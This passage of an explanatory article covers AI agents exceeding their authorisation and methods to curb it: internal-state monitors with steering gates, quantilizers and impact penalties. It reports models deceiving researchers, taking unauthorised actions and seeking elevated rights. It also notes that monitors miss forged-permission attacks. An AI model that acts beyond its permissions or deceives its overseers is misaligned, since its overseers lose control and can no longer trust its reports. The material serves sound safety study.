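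Good general training could produce these results, but so could narrow training on similar cases. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the training was narrow, because flags for less serious misbehaviour were almost as common in Astra as in Sol. This is weak evidence, since a developer might reasonably concentrate on the worst behaviour first. The post also cites stronger evidence from simulated tests by Britain's AISI, in which Astra took malicious actions in as many as 12% of runs when it was unclear whether internet access was within scope.

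The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not continue the improvement. OpenAI cancelled its release after it deceived the company's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Fayyazi and colleagues quote OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

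### Forecasting overreach from internal states

If training fails, a developer may still be able to detect an unauthorised action before it happens. Fayyazi and colleagues tried this by reading the numbers that a model computes internally. They gave four open models two versions of each task, which differed only in one fact that determined whether an important action was permitted. They found a weighted sum of the internal numbers that tended to be higher just before a forbidden action.

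The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen forbidden action scored higher than one that was not forbidden, by the same model on the same kind of task, about 94% of the time. The score flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised important actions.

Fayyazi and colleagues used the score as a gate on every action. The first time it flagged an action, the system adjusted the model's internal numbers to steer it away from the violation and had it try again. After any later flag, the system asked an approver before letting the action run. These are the results for runs that started just before a known violation, alongside the share of authorised tasks the agents completed:

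| Model | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate | Authorised tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5%, 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5%, 95% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% | 100%, 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93%, 93.5% |

Steering the model only once was much less effective. With Gemma-4, 70% of the violations that a single correction had prevented happened later in the run anyway. So a persistent agent can still commit a violation after an intervention has stopped it once, and tests that end after one action will overstate how well a safeguard works.

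Once the agent had written its plan, a monitor that read the plan predicted violations about as well as the internal score did. The internal score takes far less computation and might be more useful when a model's written reasoning reveals little. When the researchers pressed the models to leave permissions out of their reasoning, the internal scores predicted false reports better than a monitor that read the reasoning.

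It is too early to rely on this method. The tests used simulated tools and an approver that already knew the correct rule. The score seems to detect whether the model believes an action is unauthorised, so it missed cases where an attacker's forged message convinced the model that it had permission. The researchers recalibrated the score to detect many of those cases, but they did not test models trained to evade it.

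### Quantilizers

The methods so far restrict or correct an agent that still tries to do its task as well as it can. In 2016, the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed not to look for the best plan. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan if a trusted source, such as a careful human worker, were doing the task. It ranks the plans by how well they achieve the goal, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses at random among those according to their base probabilities.

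Suppose a careful worker is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which involves using a colleague's password. If that plan is the fastest, an ordinary optimiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 1% chooses at random from the fastest 100 plans, so it uses the password one time in 100.

This works for any harm, as long as its cost is never negative. The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given plan, so

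E[cost under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[cost under the base distribution].

The designer does not need to list the possible harms or measure the damage each would do. If the careful worker causes $1 of damage per task on average, a quantilizer with q = 10% causes at most $10 per task on average.

This design is weaker when a task is blocked. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 plans get past the obstacle, and all 50 overreach. With q = 1%, they make up half of the top 100, so the quantilizer overreaches half the time. The bound still holds, since it allows up to 100 times the careful worker's rate of 0.5%, but it offers little protection. Ranking honest reports of failure as highly as success would help, as it does in ordinary training.

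Retries weaken the bound further. If a harness runs a quantilizer with q = 10% up to 20 times, the expected harm can reach 200 times that of one run by the careful worker. Applying the quantilizer to each step instead of to a whole plan can be even worse. With q = 50% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become 1,024 times as likely as under the base distribution.

The hardest problem is finding a safe base distribution. Records of careful human work do not cover everything an agent might do, and current models already overreach. GPT-5, for example, sought or used elevated rights in almost half of the runs where it met a locked file. If that behaviour were the base distribution, the bound would allow a quantilizer with q = 10% to seek or use them in every run.

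### Penalties for gaining or losing abilities

An agent's own calculation can leave out the costs that fall on other people. An impact penalty tries to put such costs into the agent's objective without listing them all. One version, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve other goals. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems, developed it with colleagues. For an action a in situation s, the agent's reward becomes

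R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

R is the ordinary reward for the task. Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve the i-th of n other goals, either after taking the action or after doing nothing. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the vertical bars, the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it applies directly to acquisition.

Suppose copying an administrator's password would raise the agent's average prospects for the other goals from 0.2 to 0.8. With λ = 100, the penalty is 60. In the retry model, the benefit of copying the password is 36 when a permitted method is slow but works, and 96 when the permitted methods have run out, so the penalty outweighs the benefit only in the first case. With λ = 200, the penalty is 120, which outweighs the benefit in both cases.

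The stronger penalty also discourages useful work. If the IT department gives the agent the same password for a task worth 100, the agent's abilities grow just as much, so it turns down the password to avoid the penalty of 120. The formula measures how much power the agent gains, regardless of who granted it.

It can also miss harm to other people. Removing a customer from the waitlist may have barely changed the gym assistant's ability to achieve other goals. A related penalty, which counts situations the agent can no longer return to, would catch this removal because the assistant could not undo it. But it might not catch a copied password that the agent could delete later. Critics have also pointed out that an agent could build a helper and give it the extra power, so that the agent's own abilities hardly changed.

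Turner and colleagues have tested their penalty in small simulated worlds, where agents completed tasks with fewer side effects. An agent that uses a web browser and a command line has far more possible actions, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how each one would affect its ability to achieve many other goals. Anthropic and OpenAI don't include quantilizers or impact penalties among the safeguards they describe for their current agents. Developers do commonly generate several answers from a language model and keep the best, which resembles a quantilizer. With n answers, the expected harm is at most n times that of a single answer. But developers generally use this method to improve results, and it is only as safe as the model that wrote the answers.
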